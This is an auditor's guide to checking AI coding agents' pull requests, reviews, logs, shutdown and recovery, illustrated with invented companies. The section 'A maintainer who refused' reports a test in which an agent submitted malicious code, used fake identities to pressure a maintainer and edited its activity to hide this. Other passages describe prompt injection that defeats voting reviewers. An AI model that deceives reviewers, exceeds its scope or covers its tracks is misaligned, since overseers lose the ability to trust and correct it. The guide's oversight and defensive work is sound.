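An auditor who suspects a flaw next tries to prove it in a scratch copy with invented data. For the invoices, the auditor writes the missing test, in which a second customer requests invoice 1041, and saves the result. The auditor then repeats the test on the current main branch. If a later change has fixed the flaw, it still counts in the sample, because it passed the review gate. If the flaw is still there, customers' invoices may be exposed, and the auditor needs to tell the owner that day.

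## Judging the quality of reviews

The invoice download that lets one customer read another's invoice could have reached the main branch with a valid approval. GitHub would record who approved it, when, and for which commit, but not whether that person had opened the file. One of Bashi AI's two engineers told Manji that re-approving a change after a branch update took "close to zero effort" if the code was the same, and GitHub shows that approval the same way as one that followed an hour of review.

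When a sampled change has a flaw, the auditor wants to know whether the reviewer looked and missed it or never looked. A reviewer who missed it may need help spotting that kind of flaw, while one who never looked may have too many pull requests to review. The auditor should also examine the reviews of some clean changes from the random sample, because hindsight makes anyone who missed a flaw look careless.

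### Signs that somebody examined the change

The easiest sign of a review's quality to calculate is the time the reviewer had per changed line. GitHub records when a reviewer submits a review but not when they start reading, so the auditor can measure only the time from the latest push to the approval. This is the longest the reviewer could have spent on that version.

The time a reviewer takes to approve a change is weak evidence of how carefully they read it. At Bashi AI, agents built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, and one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. The combined change had 1,325 lines, which works out to less than half a second per line, but the engineer could have read everything beforehand and submitted the approvals together. After an agent combined the pull requests, the engineer had at most 34 minutes to check the result, or about a second and a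 half per line, but had presumably seen most of the lines before. A long gap before approval is even weaker evidence, since the pull request may have sat unread over a weekend. Generated files also distort the time per line. Comparing reviewers with their own times on similar changes is probably more useful than setting a fixed limit.

Comments are better evidence if they led to a change. On the invoice pull request, a good sign would be a person asking whose invoices the page can fetch, followed by a commit that adds the ownership check. The number of comments is much less informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, although the review rate for pull requests without signs of AI stayed at about 80%. Reviewers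 may have become less attentive, but the changes may also have grown longer, or agents may have caught the minor problems first.

The amount of discussion is an ambiguous sign of review quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They might have been more careful, or the code might have needed more correction. A good review of a good change may also produce no comments.

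The auditor also has to check who wrote the comments. The engineer's approvals of the eight pull requests each came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters, which looks thorough, but one of the engineers said that agents draft such reviews. Copilot's own comments are easier to identify, because GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that its API can identify them. A resolved comment is weak evidence that someone other than Copilot checked the fix, because Copilot now resolves its own comments when a new commit addresses them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Since August, people who resolve a Copilot comment themselves have been able to give a reason.

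A test that the reviewer ran is the best of these signs if it could have revealed something the required checks could not. On one agent-built pull request at Bashi AI, a test passed on GitHub but failed in three of five runs on an engineer's machine. The engineer called it "green by luck", and the problem was fixed before the merge. Rerunning the required checks adds much less evidence. Tests run on a reviewer's own machine appear on GitHub only if the reviewer posts the output, so a missing record doesn't mean that nobody ran any. Even when a review reports a test, an agent may have run it and written the report.

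Interviews can fill these gaps, but people forget, and most reviewers know what a careful reviewer is supposed to say.

### How often people review agents' pull requests

The largest count comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines the agents' pull requests in the AIDev data from repositories with at least 100 stars, then compares them with people's pull requests in the repositories where the data includes both.

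| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| People's comments that gave an agent an instruction | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

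The low overall figure of 15.9% seems to have more to do with the repositories than with who wrote the code, because in the shared repositories people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as they did for other people's. But what they did in those reviews differed. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error. These comments show that a person took part, but not that they evaluated the code.

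Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with a set of rules. The rules agreed with a hand check of 800 comments 96.5% of the time. Their category for ordinary human review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much evaluation took place. But they counted an approval without a comment as no review. An auditor with a company's own records can count those approvals separately. In Amplifying's newer but much smaller sample, which included only merged pull requests, 44% had human reviews.

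### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
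| Initial trust in the code is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If part of the change remained uncertain, I would block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written pull requests harder to approve, about 40% mentioned missing project context. The code might work by itself but ignore a business rule or an earlier design decision, as the invoice download did.

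These are answers to a questionnaire, not observations of reviews. The researchers recruited people through public email addresses and LinkedIn, and those who replied may care more about reviewing than most. In an experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no statistically supported difference, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. So developers who sincerely report being stricter with agents may not be, particularly on complicated changes.

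Manji asked Bashi AI's two engineers similar questions. One gave a rating of three out of five and the other four when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. They gave the same ratings when asked whether these reviews took as much effort as reviewing a colleague's work.

The first engineer uses agents that "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review". The engineer then checks the agents' findings, often against real data, and decides whether to block the change. The second engineer looks at the tests the coding agent wrote and watches for overcomplicated code. Both said reviewing mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values.

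With only two respondents, the survey illustrates how people review but doesn't measure it. Manji is also their manager, so they may have been reluctant to criticise the process. Regardless of the survey's limits, the first engineer's method has a weakness, because someone who checks an agent's findings can reject the false ones but may not notice what the agent missed.

### The case for leaving most reviews to agents

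If agents already do much of the reading, a company might ask what the person adds. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in June that for most changes the answer is too little to justify the cost. The argument in *The End of Code Review* goes roughly like this:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of what is changing. Agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply.
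2. Having people review everything that agents write is unsustainable. The agents write faster than people can read, so the queue grows and reviewers start approving whatever looks right.
3. Developers in large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on reviews. As agents improve, fewer defects remain for people to find, but the cost stays the same.

Monperrus would therefore let an independent agent approve routine changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. A person would probably still review the online shop's login and payment code.

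The paper collects existing evidence and does not test the idea. Its main evidence is that agents went from fixing under 2% of the issues in the SWE-bench benchmark to over 70% in about two years. This is impressive, but the benchmark measures whether an agent can fix a problem somebody has described, not whether it will notice a problem on its own. The evidence that people rubber-stamp agents' code is weaker, because the paper cites a 2015 article about reviews at Microsoft, which predates coding agents. That article found that human reviews seldom catch deep bugs, so an auditor should not assume that one more human reviewer would have caught the invoice flaw.

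Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, starts from the same difference in speed but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Monperrus. Osmani argues that reviewing is more valuable now that writing code is fast, because the hard part is deciding whether to trust the code. Their positions are closer in practice, because Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests and Monperrus keeps people for the riskiest ones. They disagree mainly about the ordinary changes in between.

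Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them without a human reviewer, and the average merge time has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. These figures don't show whether the faster process is equally safe. To check that, an auditor would need to sample agent-approved and human-approved changes separately and allow for the agent presumably getting the easier ones.

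### How well agent reviewers perform

GitHub published detailed figures for Copilot code review on 30 November, in a post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Copilot now has three tiers, each of which runs several reviewing agents and combines their findings. In the table, precision is the share of Copilot's findings that were real issues, and recall is the share of real issues it found.

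| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agents | 4, all using one small model | 3, all using one larger model | 8, using three models |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Critical findings that developers fixed | 59.9% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

Even Max misses about a third of the known issues, and the true share is probably higher because GitHub estimates recall by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that people or other agents identified. If everybody missed the invoice flaw, it would not count against Copilot. Another agent judges how serious each finding is and whether the developers fixed it. GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, but the experiments for the other tiers included outside pull requests, so the results are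 not strictly comparable across tiers. The experiments did not measure how many of the same issues a human reviewer would find without help, although Monperrus's argument depends on that comparison.

An auditor who sees a Copilot review should find out which tier produced it. GitHub says that since 17 November, an "Adaptive" setting has matched the depth of review to each pull request, so two reviews in the same repository may have involved very different amounts of checking.

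Anthropic described a similar system in March in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. It says its agents report problems in 84% of the company's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, but only people can approve pull requests. The share of all its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. An auditor who didn't separate agents' comments from people's might mistake this increase for engineers becoming much more attentive.

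### Blind spots, injected text and accountability

Monperrus proposes using several reviewing agents to address shared blind spots. GitHub's post shows both the value and the limits of this approach. If a reviewing agent has a 60% chance of noticing a bug, two independent runs have an 84% chance and three have a 94% chance. In general, if each of *n* independent runs has probability *p* of finding the bug, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

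The formula works only if the misses are random. If the model never notices a particular kind of flaw, *p* is zero, and a hundred runs will not find it. Using different models helps, though less than one might expect from the formula. At $3 per pull request, combining an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic raised the share of critical bugs found in GitHub's benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%. The auditor should ask whether the agent that wrote a change and the agents that reviewed it use the same model.

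Injected text is a more serious objection, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against it. Copilot's Lite tier combines the findings of four reviewers by voting, and all four use GPT-5.6 Luna. This model followed several real attackers' instructions when Nakibly and Babo replayed them. They did not test Copilot, which may have other protections. But an instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a vote among them adds little protection.

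The remaining objection is that someone must be accountable for a bad change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a pull request written by a person. Monperrus replies that companies can govern agent reviews like any other automated check and keep a named person for regulated code. That could work if the company records who owns the rule that lets an agent approve changes, which changes the rule covers, and who responds when it fails. The owner is then accountable for the rule, and nobody has to claim to have read each change.

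### How Anthropic divides the work

Anthropic reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (13 October 2026) that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. If people spent five minutes reviewing each of 30,000 changes, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 300 people.

At the company, agents comment on nearly every change. According to Manji, who cites Anthropic's account, engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line, and most of the automated testing now happens after the merge but before deployment. The engineers therefore decide whether the company wants the change, while the agents and the later tests look for mistakes in the code.

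This is a reasonable division, but it changes what an auditor can conclude from each record. An approval no longer means that a person read the code, so the company's policy should state what it does mean. A merge can also come before its tests. Such a change would fail the merge test described earlier even if the company had followed its own process, so the auditor has to check the test results for the version that the company deployed. Anthropic has also largely stopped using pull requests for this code. A post by Willison (2026), also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces a chart in which an in-house review system called Antique had almost entirely replaced pull requests by mid-July. An auditor would need that system's records as well as GitHub's.

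Intent is hard to judge from a description that an agent wrote. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said that when AI wrote the change, they spent a smaller share of their time on the description and a larger share on running the code. An engineer who reviews only the intent should therefore compare the change with the original request, which a person is more likely to have written.

### A maintainer who refused

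Agents can try to manipulate human reviewers too. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real project and endorsed it from a second account. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

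The conditions were unusual in more ways than the open internet access and the disabled filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

The maintainer's refusal shows what a human reviewer can add, but the institute warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being vigilant.

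An audit of merged changes leaves out refusals like this one, so the auditor should also read some pull requests that reviewers rejected. At Bashi AI, reviewers asked for changes on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged from 28 September to 16 October. If a team has never rejected an agent's work or asked for changes to it, the agents may be very good, or the reviewers may not be checking the work closely.

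### Questions about one merged change

The auditor should interview the reviewer soon after the merge and ask about a particular pull request. It helps to ask the first question before the reviewer opens the page, and then let them look at it, since the aim is not to test their memory. The auditor can compare most of the answers with a record:

| Question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
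| What was this change for, and what harm could it have done? | The original request |
| Which parts did you read yourself, and what did you leave to agents or tests? | The list of changed files, and the agents' session records |
| Who wrote the text of your review? | The reviewing agent's transcript, if there is one |
| What did you run or try that the required checks did not? | Saved output, or a repeat of the test |
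| Which business rule or existing code did you check it against? | The rule or code itself |
| What did you look at again after the last commit? | The differences between the last two versions |
| Were you unsure about anything when you approved it? | Comments, and any later fixes |
| Who could have explained the code to you? | The person who started the agent |
| What would have made you refuse it? | Pull requests that this reviewer has rejected |

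For the invoice download, a reviewer might answer the fourth question by saying they logged in and downloaded an invoice. The auditor would then ask whose invoice it was, and whether the reviewer had tried to open anyone else's.

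## Checking logs, shutdown and recovery

Suppose the online shop learns in December that the download page an agent wrote in August lets customers read each other's invoices. The shop has to find out how the page got into a release and what else the agent did, and it may want to stop the agent in the meantime. An auditor can test in advance whether the shop could do this. Some of the records the shop would need expire within days, and others exist only if an administrator enabled them beforehand.

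### Tracing a change back to its request

If Copilot cloud agent wrote the page, the auditor can start from the release and work backwards:

1. The release workflow's log should show which commit it built, and GitHub links that commit to its pull request.
2. The co-author line on Copilot's commits names the person who gave it the task, and the `Agent-Logs-Url` line, which GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) introduced in March, links to the session log.
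3. The session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. By default, anyone with access to the repository can open it, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*.
4. In the audit log, the `pull_request.create` event has an `agent_session_id` that should match the session. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains that the `user` field names the person who initiated the event.
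5. The session starts from an issue or a message, which the auditor compares with the finished change. Users can redirect a running session with further prompts, so the issue alone may not explain the result.

An auditor can easily lose the trail at the start. If the team squashes its pull requests, the commit on main doesn't carry the agent's signature, so the auditor has to open the original commits in the pull request. When an agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's name, steps 3 and 4 may yield only that name and any surviving transcript.

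Copilot's commits carry a signature, which GitHub checks before it displays the word "Verified". According to GitHub, this shows that the agent really made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. An agent that has just obeyed a prompt injection signs its commits in the same way, so the signature is no evidence that the code is safe. The other records have limits too:

| Record | How long it lasts | What it cannot prove |
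|---|---|---|
| Copilot session log | Users can archive a cloud session but not delete it | That the reasoning in the log is what really led to the change |
| Signature | As long as the commit | That the code is safe or that anybody reviewed it |
| Co-author line | As long as the commit | That the person read the code |
| Enterprise audit log | 180 days, or 7 for Git events (pushes, fetches and clones) | Why somebody acted, or which pages they looked at |
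| Workflow log | 90 days by default; at most 90 in public repositories and 400 in private ones | That the job did only what it printed |

GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents* explains that a workflow log contains only what the steps print. This limit matters most after an attack. If an agent's job sent a password to an outside server, the log may have no trace of it. GitHub also destroys its hosted machines after each job, so nobody can examine the disk later. A company that runs jobs on its own machines may have network logs that recorded the connection.

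#### What expires, and what each plan leaves out

If the shop has an enterprise account and the auditor starts on 5 December, the audit log reaches back to about 8 June. According to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, the log displays only the past three months by default. An auditor who doesn't enter a date range will therefore see no entries from July or August. The July entries begin to expire around 28 December. GitHub's own log no longer has any Git events from the audit period.

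Smaller plans keep less:

- GitHub Free and Team show no Git events or requests to GitHub's API.
- An organisation outside an enterprise gets seven days of Git events. It cannot view API requests or stream its audit log, which means sending a continuous copy to the company's own system.
- GitHub Enterprise Cloud allows streaming, but an administrator has to set it up. GitHub's *Prepare for a security incident* notes that API requests and IP addresses need their own settings.

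GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July a separate stream of Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls for enterprises that manage their employees' accounts. Without the stream, an owner can retrieve only the last 48 hours of this data. The stream cuts any record over 1 MB and marks it `truncated`, so the auditor should check for that field before treating a long session as complete.

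Streaming the logs also protects them from the agent. Anyone with a suitable credential can delete a workflow run, and in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A company that cannot stream its logs can export them every week to storage that no agent can reach.

### Events that should raise an alert

The auditor also has to check which events trigger a human review of the logs. Most of the event names below come from GitHub's *Investigation areas*.

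| What to watch for | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Somebody removes or disables a protection | `repository_ruleset.destroy`, and other events ending in `.disable`, `.delete` or `.destroy` |
| Somebody overrides branch protection | `protected_branch.policy_override` |
| An account joins a bypass list | A change to an existing ruleset |
| An agent edits a workflow | A push that changes `.github/workflows/` |
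| An app, deploy key, webhook or company-run machine gains access | `integration_installation.create`, `public_key.create`, `hook.create`, `org.register_self_hosted_runner` |
| Somebody copies many repositories | Large numbers of `git.clone` or `git.fetch` |
| An agent contacts an unfamiliar address | Copilot's firewall warnings, or the company's network logs |
| Somebody deletes a workflow run | `workflows.delete_workflow_run` |

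An alert on deleted rulesets will not catch a new bypass account, because the ruleset still exists. Edits to workflow files are even harder to detect, because GitHub's code search covers only the default branch. It misses workflows that an agent has changed on its own branch, where they may already have run. One solution is a webhook, through which GitHub automatically sends another system a list of the files changed in each push.

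The approval rule at Bashi AI was once off for only ten seconds, so a nightly comparison of settings would have missed it. The auditor can make each of these changes in the scratch repository and record how long a person takes to respond. The auditor can also ask what the team did about the last few real alerts. If ordinary agent work sets off two hundred alerts a day, probably nobody reads them.

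### The shutdown exercise

A shutdown exercise measures how long the company takes to stop an agent completely. The auditor arranges the exercise with the agent's owner. It takes place in the scratch repository while a harmless task is running and a pull request is waiting to merge. The exercise should use new credentials created for it, since GitHub cannot reactivate revoked ones (GitHub, 2026). Before starting, the team confirms that each credential works.

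The clock starts when somebody decides to stop the agent. GitHub's *Responding to a security incident* advises teams to save evidence before they clean up and to record who took each action and when. The shop's record might look like this, if the exercise covers its login agent and a Claude Code session that uses a developer's classic token:

| Step | Finished after | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
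| Stop new sessions | 3 minutes | Labelling an issue "agent" starts nothing |
| Suspend the app | 5 minutes | GitHub refuses to give the app a new token |
| Revoke tokens and keys | 32 minutes | The settings pages no longer list them |
| Cancel running jobs | 39 minutes | No run is still in progress |
| Cancel queued merges | 43 minutes | None of the agents' pull requests is waiting to merge |
| Try the old credentials | 50 minutes | Every request fails |

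In this invented example, the third step took 27 minutes because the developer who owned the classic token was in a meeting. Knowing this is more useful to the shop than knowing the total time, because it can prevent the delay by replacing the token with a credential that several people can revoke.

Blocking new sessions leaves the current ones running. Somebody has to open each Copilot session and click "Stop session", which ends the run but keeps any commits the agent has already pushed. Developers have to close any sessions running on their own machines.

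**Suspending an app** blocks it from the organisation's repositories and is easy to reverse. According to GitHub, suspension doesn't affect the permission individual members gave the app to act for them, so they have to withdraw that separately.

**Revoking credentials** is the most complicated step. GitHub lists a different procedure for almost every type:

| Credential | Who can stop it | What the team might overlook |
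|---|---|---|
| App installation token | The app's owner, or an organisation owner who uninstalls the app | The enterprise's bulk controls do not affect it |
| App token that acts for a user | The user | It lasts eight hours, but the refresh token that renews it lasts six months |
| Fine-grained personal token | The user or an organisation owner | SSH keys (another way to log in) created with the token still work after an organisation owner revokes it |
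| Classic personal token | The user, or anyone who has the token itself | Organisation owners cannot see it |
| Deploy key | A repository administrator | The bulk controls do not affect it |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Nobody directly | It works until the job ends |

Because of the last row, a team with two people available should have one cancel jobs while the other revokes credentials.

It is hard to shut out an agent that works through a person's account without also shutting out the person. In June, GitHub gave enterprise owners a way to cut off all of one user's credentials (*Self-service credential revocation for incident response*, 2026). Two months later, it let them choose a single type of credential and extended the bulk controls to organisations (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). An administrator can now revoke a developer's tokens and leave the SSH keys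 alone, but an agent on the developer's laptop may be able to use those keys. The controls also depend on single sign-on or company-managed accounts, so a company with neither has to contact the developer.

Cancelling a job does not always stop it. According to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*, a job with the condition `if: always()` keeps running, and GitHub can take five minutes to end a job that does not stop when cancelled. For jobs that still do not stop, GitHub (2023) added a "force-cancel" API request that overrides such conditions. The test job in the exercise should include `if: always()` to show whether anyone on the team knows about the force-cancel request.

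**Queued merges** can go through after everything else has stopped, because they no longer need the agent. Somebody can click "Merge when ready" before a pull request meets the requirements, and GitHub adds it to the queue once it does, so the team has to check open pull requests as well as the queue. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* says that the command-line tool can add a pull request to the queue but cannot display the queue or remove anything from it. The team therefore needs the website or the API for this step. A merge queue from another vendor has to be stopped separately.

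The team ends the exercise by trying every old credential, including the SSH keys. It should repeat the requests that succeeded before the exercise. An empty settings page doesn't prove that the credentials have stopped working, as Cline discovered when a token it believed it had deleted still worked.

### The recovery exercise

An agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests in under a minute, so even a fast shutdown can leave changes to undo. The recovery exercise starts with finding everything the audited agent did in a chosen period, such as the last two weeks of August.

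For Copilot, the team can start a list of the agent's actions by filtering the enterprise audit log with `actor:Copilot`. The team then adds commits with the agent's name, merges by the accounts the agent used, and entries from each repository's activity view, which shows pushes, merges and deleted branches by account. Unmerged branches also belong on the list because their code may have run. The list should also include release tags, changes to settings, and anything that would let an intruder return, such as a new deploy key, webhook or app.

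The audit team can test its search for the agent's changes by first having a colleague use the agent's account to make ten changes in a scratch repository, including an unsigned commit, an unmerged branch and a new deploy key. If the team finds only seven, the three it missed show which records it forgot to search.

#### Reverting and rebuilding

The team then reverts one change by adding a new commit that undoes it. The auditor should choose a change that later work has built on, because the newest one will usually revert without conflicts. The revert needs the same approval and tests as any other change, unless the emergency team uses its bypass, which should leave a record. GitHub's incident guide suggests giving well-defined follow-up tasks to Copilot, but that seems unwise while Copilot is the agent under investigation.

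After the revert, the team builds a new release from the repaired commit. It should not use the old cache, and it should reinstall known-good versions of the dependencies from trusted sources. If the build normally runs on the company's own machine, the team should also set up a fresh machine, because an earlier job could have left something behind on the old one. The exercise is complete when the shop is running the new version and a second customer can no longer open invoice 1041.

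#### What a revert cannot undo

Reverting the code cannot take back a secret that somebody has copied. If the agent exposed the shop's payment key, anyone who has the key can use it until the payment company cancels it, so the shop needs to get the key cancelled as well as replace the copy stored on GitHub.

The team reads the workflow file and lists every secret the agent's jobs could reach in the repository, its deployment environments and the organisation. GitHub advises replacing any that the agent might have exposed, even without proof of exposure. For the exercise, the team can replace a test key from the payment company and confirm that the old one fails. In a real incident, it would also search the payment company's records for earlier use of the key, since cancelling the key does not reverse payments already made with it.

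The company also cannot fully recall a published package. The registry may let it withdraw the bad version, but customers who installed that version still have it, and the code may already have run on their machines. The company has to publish a repaired version under a new number and tell users to check their machines and replace any secrets the package could have read. An auditor can ask the team to draft that notice during the exercise, including the affected version numbers and the hours when they were available.

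## Rating the findings

The tests produce separate facts, such as a merge that nobody approved or a token with more permissions than its task needs. To turn a fact into a finding, the auditor has to identify the requirement it breaks, explain why it happened and describe the harm it has done or could do. A rating then helps the company decide what to fix first.

### The parts of a finding

The US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) are for audits of government programmes. The current revision applies to performance audits, which examine how well a programme works, that began on or after 15 December 2025. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) cover internal audits in any organisation. A private company's auditor doesn't have to follow the government standards, but both sets of standards describe a finding in nearly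 the same way.

GAO's *Requirements* for evidence and findings list the first four of these parts, and the recommendation follows from them:

- The **criterion** is what should be true, according to a policy, contract or standard.
- The **condition** is what the auditor observed.
- The **cause** is the reason for the gap between the two.
- The **effect** is the harm that the gap has done or could do.
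- The **recommendation** is the action that would remove the cause.

The cause usually takes the most work to establish. The IIA suggests asking a series of "why" questions with the managers responsible, who may know things the records don't show. If an old approval counted towards a merge, the immediate cause is a setting. But if that setting came from a template the company uses for every new repository, correcting it in one repository will not prevent the same failure in others.

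Some companies have no policy on agents, so the auditor has no criterion. The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a practice guide from December 2025, tells auditors to agree on a criterion with the board or senior management. They should do this before testing, since a criterion chosen afterwards will look as if the auditor picked it to produce a finding.

### Three findings at an invented company

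Harrow Lane is an invented company that makes appointment software for dental clinics. It has 40 repositories. One is public and contains the connector, a program that clinics install on their own computers. In one quarter the company's protected branches took 1,200 merges, of which an agent had opened 480. The auditor ran the merge test on those 480, checked the agent's permissions and traced the input to its workflows. The results make three findings:

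| | Open workflow | Missing approvals | Rule editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Only staff may write to the company's repositories | A person must approve the revision that merges | Only the organisation's owners may change branch protection |
| Condition | Any GitHub user can trigger one agentic workflow, in the connector's repository, whose token can write code | 60 of the agent's 480 merges (12.5%) had no person's approval on the merged revision | The agent can edit branch protection in 6 of 40 repositories |
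| Cause | The team let outsiders start the agent so that it could answer customers, but left its write access in place | The template for new repositories keeps old approvals valid and lets agents' approvals count | The agent once needed the permission to set up repositories, and nobody removed it |
| Effect | An outsider could put code on a branch of the connector's repository | Two of the 60 changes brought exploitable flaws into released software | The agent could switch off the approval rule and merge its own work |
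| Recommendation | Give the agent a read-only token, and let a separate job write code only after a staff member agrees | Correct the template and every repository made from it | Remove the permission, and set the rules for the whole organisation |

GAO's *Report Content* tells auditors to relate the cases they found to the number they examined, which at Harrow Lane means 60 of 480 merges. Reporting "60 of 1,200", or 5%, as Harrow Lane's managers might prefer, would imply that a person approved all 720 merges the auditor did not test. GAO also advises against adjectives that imply criticism. "Sixty of 480" is more informative than "an alarming number" and harder to dispute.

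The auditor read all 60 changes that merged without the required approval and found flaws in two. One let a clinic see another clinic's patients, and the other let a logged-in user open private files on the server. A reviewer might have missed both flaws, and nobody has read the 420 approved changes to see whether flaws are less common there. The auditor should therefore report that two flawed changes merged without the required approval, not that approval would have stopped them.

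The two flaws also need their own bug reports, because correcting the template will not fix them. The auditor reported each one the day it was discovered.

### Choosing a rating

The IIA's standards base a finding's significance on how likely the harm is and how large it would be, after accounting for existing controls. For a coding agent, likelihood is hard to estimate directly, so the auditor can ask who could trigger the failure, what it would affect and what else could prevent it.

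The IIA's practice guide calls three levels the most basic scale and warns that a ten-level scale leads to unnecessary debates. Harrow Lane uses four, which its board agreed to before the audit:

| Rating | Definition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider could alter a release or read customers' data, and no tested control would stop it | Same day |
| High | Harmful changes have reached customers, or a single control stops an outsider from causing this | 30 days |
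| Medium | Harm would take an insider or an agent's mistake, and there is no sign that it has happened | 90 days |
| Low | Little harm is possible, or several tested controls stand in the way | Next planned update |

The auditor then applies the definitions to each finding separately:

| | Open workflow | Missing approvals | Rule editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trigger it? | Anyone with a GitHub account | Nobody has to, because it happens in ordinary work | The agent by mistake, or an employee who directs it |
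| What would it reach? | Unmerged branches of one repository | Released code that handles patients' data | The main branches of six repositories |
| What stands in the way? | The approval rule on the main branch | Tests and scanners, which passed both flaws | Nothing: the log records a change, but nobody gets an alert |
| How strong is the evidence? | In a scratch copy, the agent obeyed an outsider's harmless instruction in two of five attempts | GitHub's records of all 480 merges, and a reading of all 60 failures | The agent's credential changed a rule in a scratch repository; the log shows no real case |
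| Rating | High | High | Medium |

A control should lower a rating only if the auditor has tested it. The open workflow is rated High rather than Critical because the connector's repository blocked an unapproved merge, dismisses old approvals, and accounts for none of the 60 failures.

Weak evidence should not lower a rating. If it does, readers can't tell whether a "Medium" means a severe problem that is uncertain or a minor one that is certain. It is better to report the strength of the evidence separately and narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. GAO forbids auditors to rest a finding on insufficient evidence, and treats direct observation as generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Harrow Lane's auditor can say that the agent is able to edit the rules, because the auditor tested this, but not that it has done so.

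Missing evidence can be a finding too. If Harrow Lane had let a month's test results expire, the auditor could report that the company cannot show that the month's changes passed their tests.

#### Why CVSS does not suit a missing approval

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores their severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw, whether they need an account, and how far they could expose data, alter it or make the system unavailable. CVSS suits the two flaws the auditor found because each is a particular defect with a predictable effect.

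The effect of a missing approval depends on what the unapproved change contains. Suppose an analyst using CVSS version 3.1 assumes that anyone on the internet could easily exploit the change. The score is 0 if the change is harmless and 9.8 if it gives an attacker full control of the system, so the analyst's guess about the change determines almost the whole score. CVSS also has no input for frequency, so one missing approval would score the same as sixty.

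The open workflow is a better fit because an outsider can attack it. But the basic score leaves out the approval rule that protects the main branch, so the analyst would have to account for it using the optional adjustments for a company's own controls.

#### What an estimate of expected loss adds

An expected loss is the chance of a harmful event in a year multiplied by its cost. For the missing approvals, two flaws a quarter would make eight a year if nothing changed. If each flaw has a 1% to 10% chance of being exploited before its repair, and an incident costs between $100,000 and $1 million, the expected loss is between $8,000 (8 × 0.01 × $100,000) and $800,000 (8 × 0.1 × $1 million) a year.

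A range this wide is poor for ranking findings but can still help with a decision. If reviewers would catch half of the flaws, requiring their approval would save between $4,000 and $400,000 a year. Reviewing 60 more changes a quarter at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours a year, or $6,000 at $100 an hour. The reviews save more than they cost unless nearly every assumption is at its most optimistic. A manager who disagrees can change one of the numbers, which isn't possible when the argument is over whether something "feels" High.

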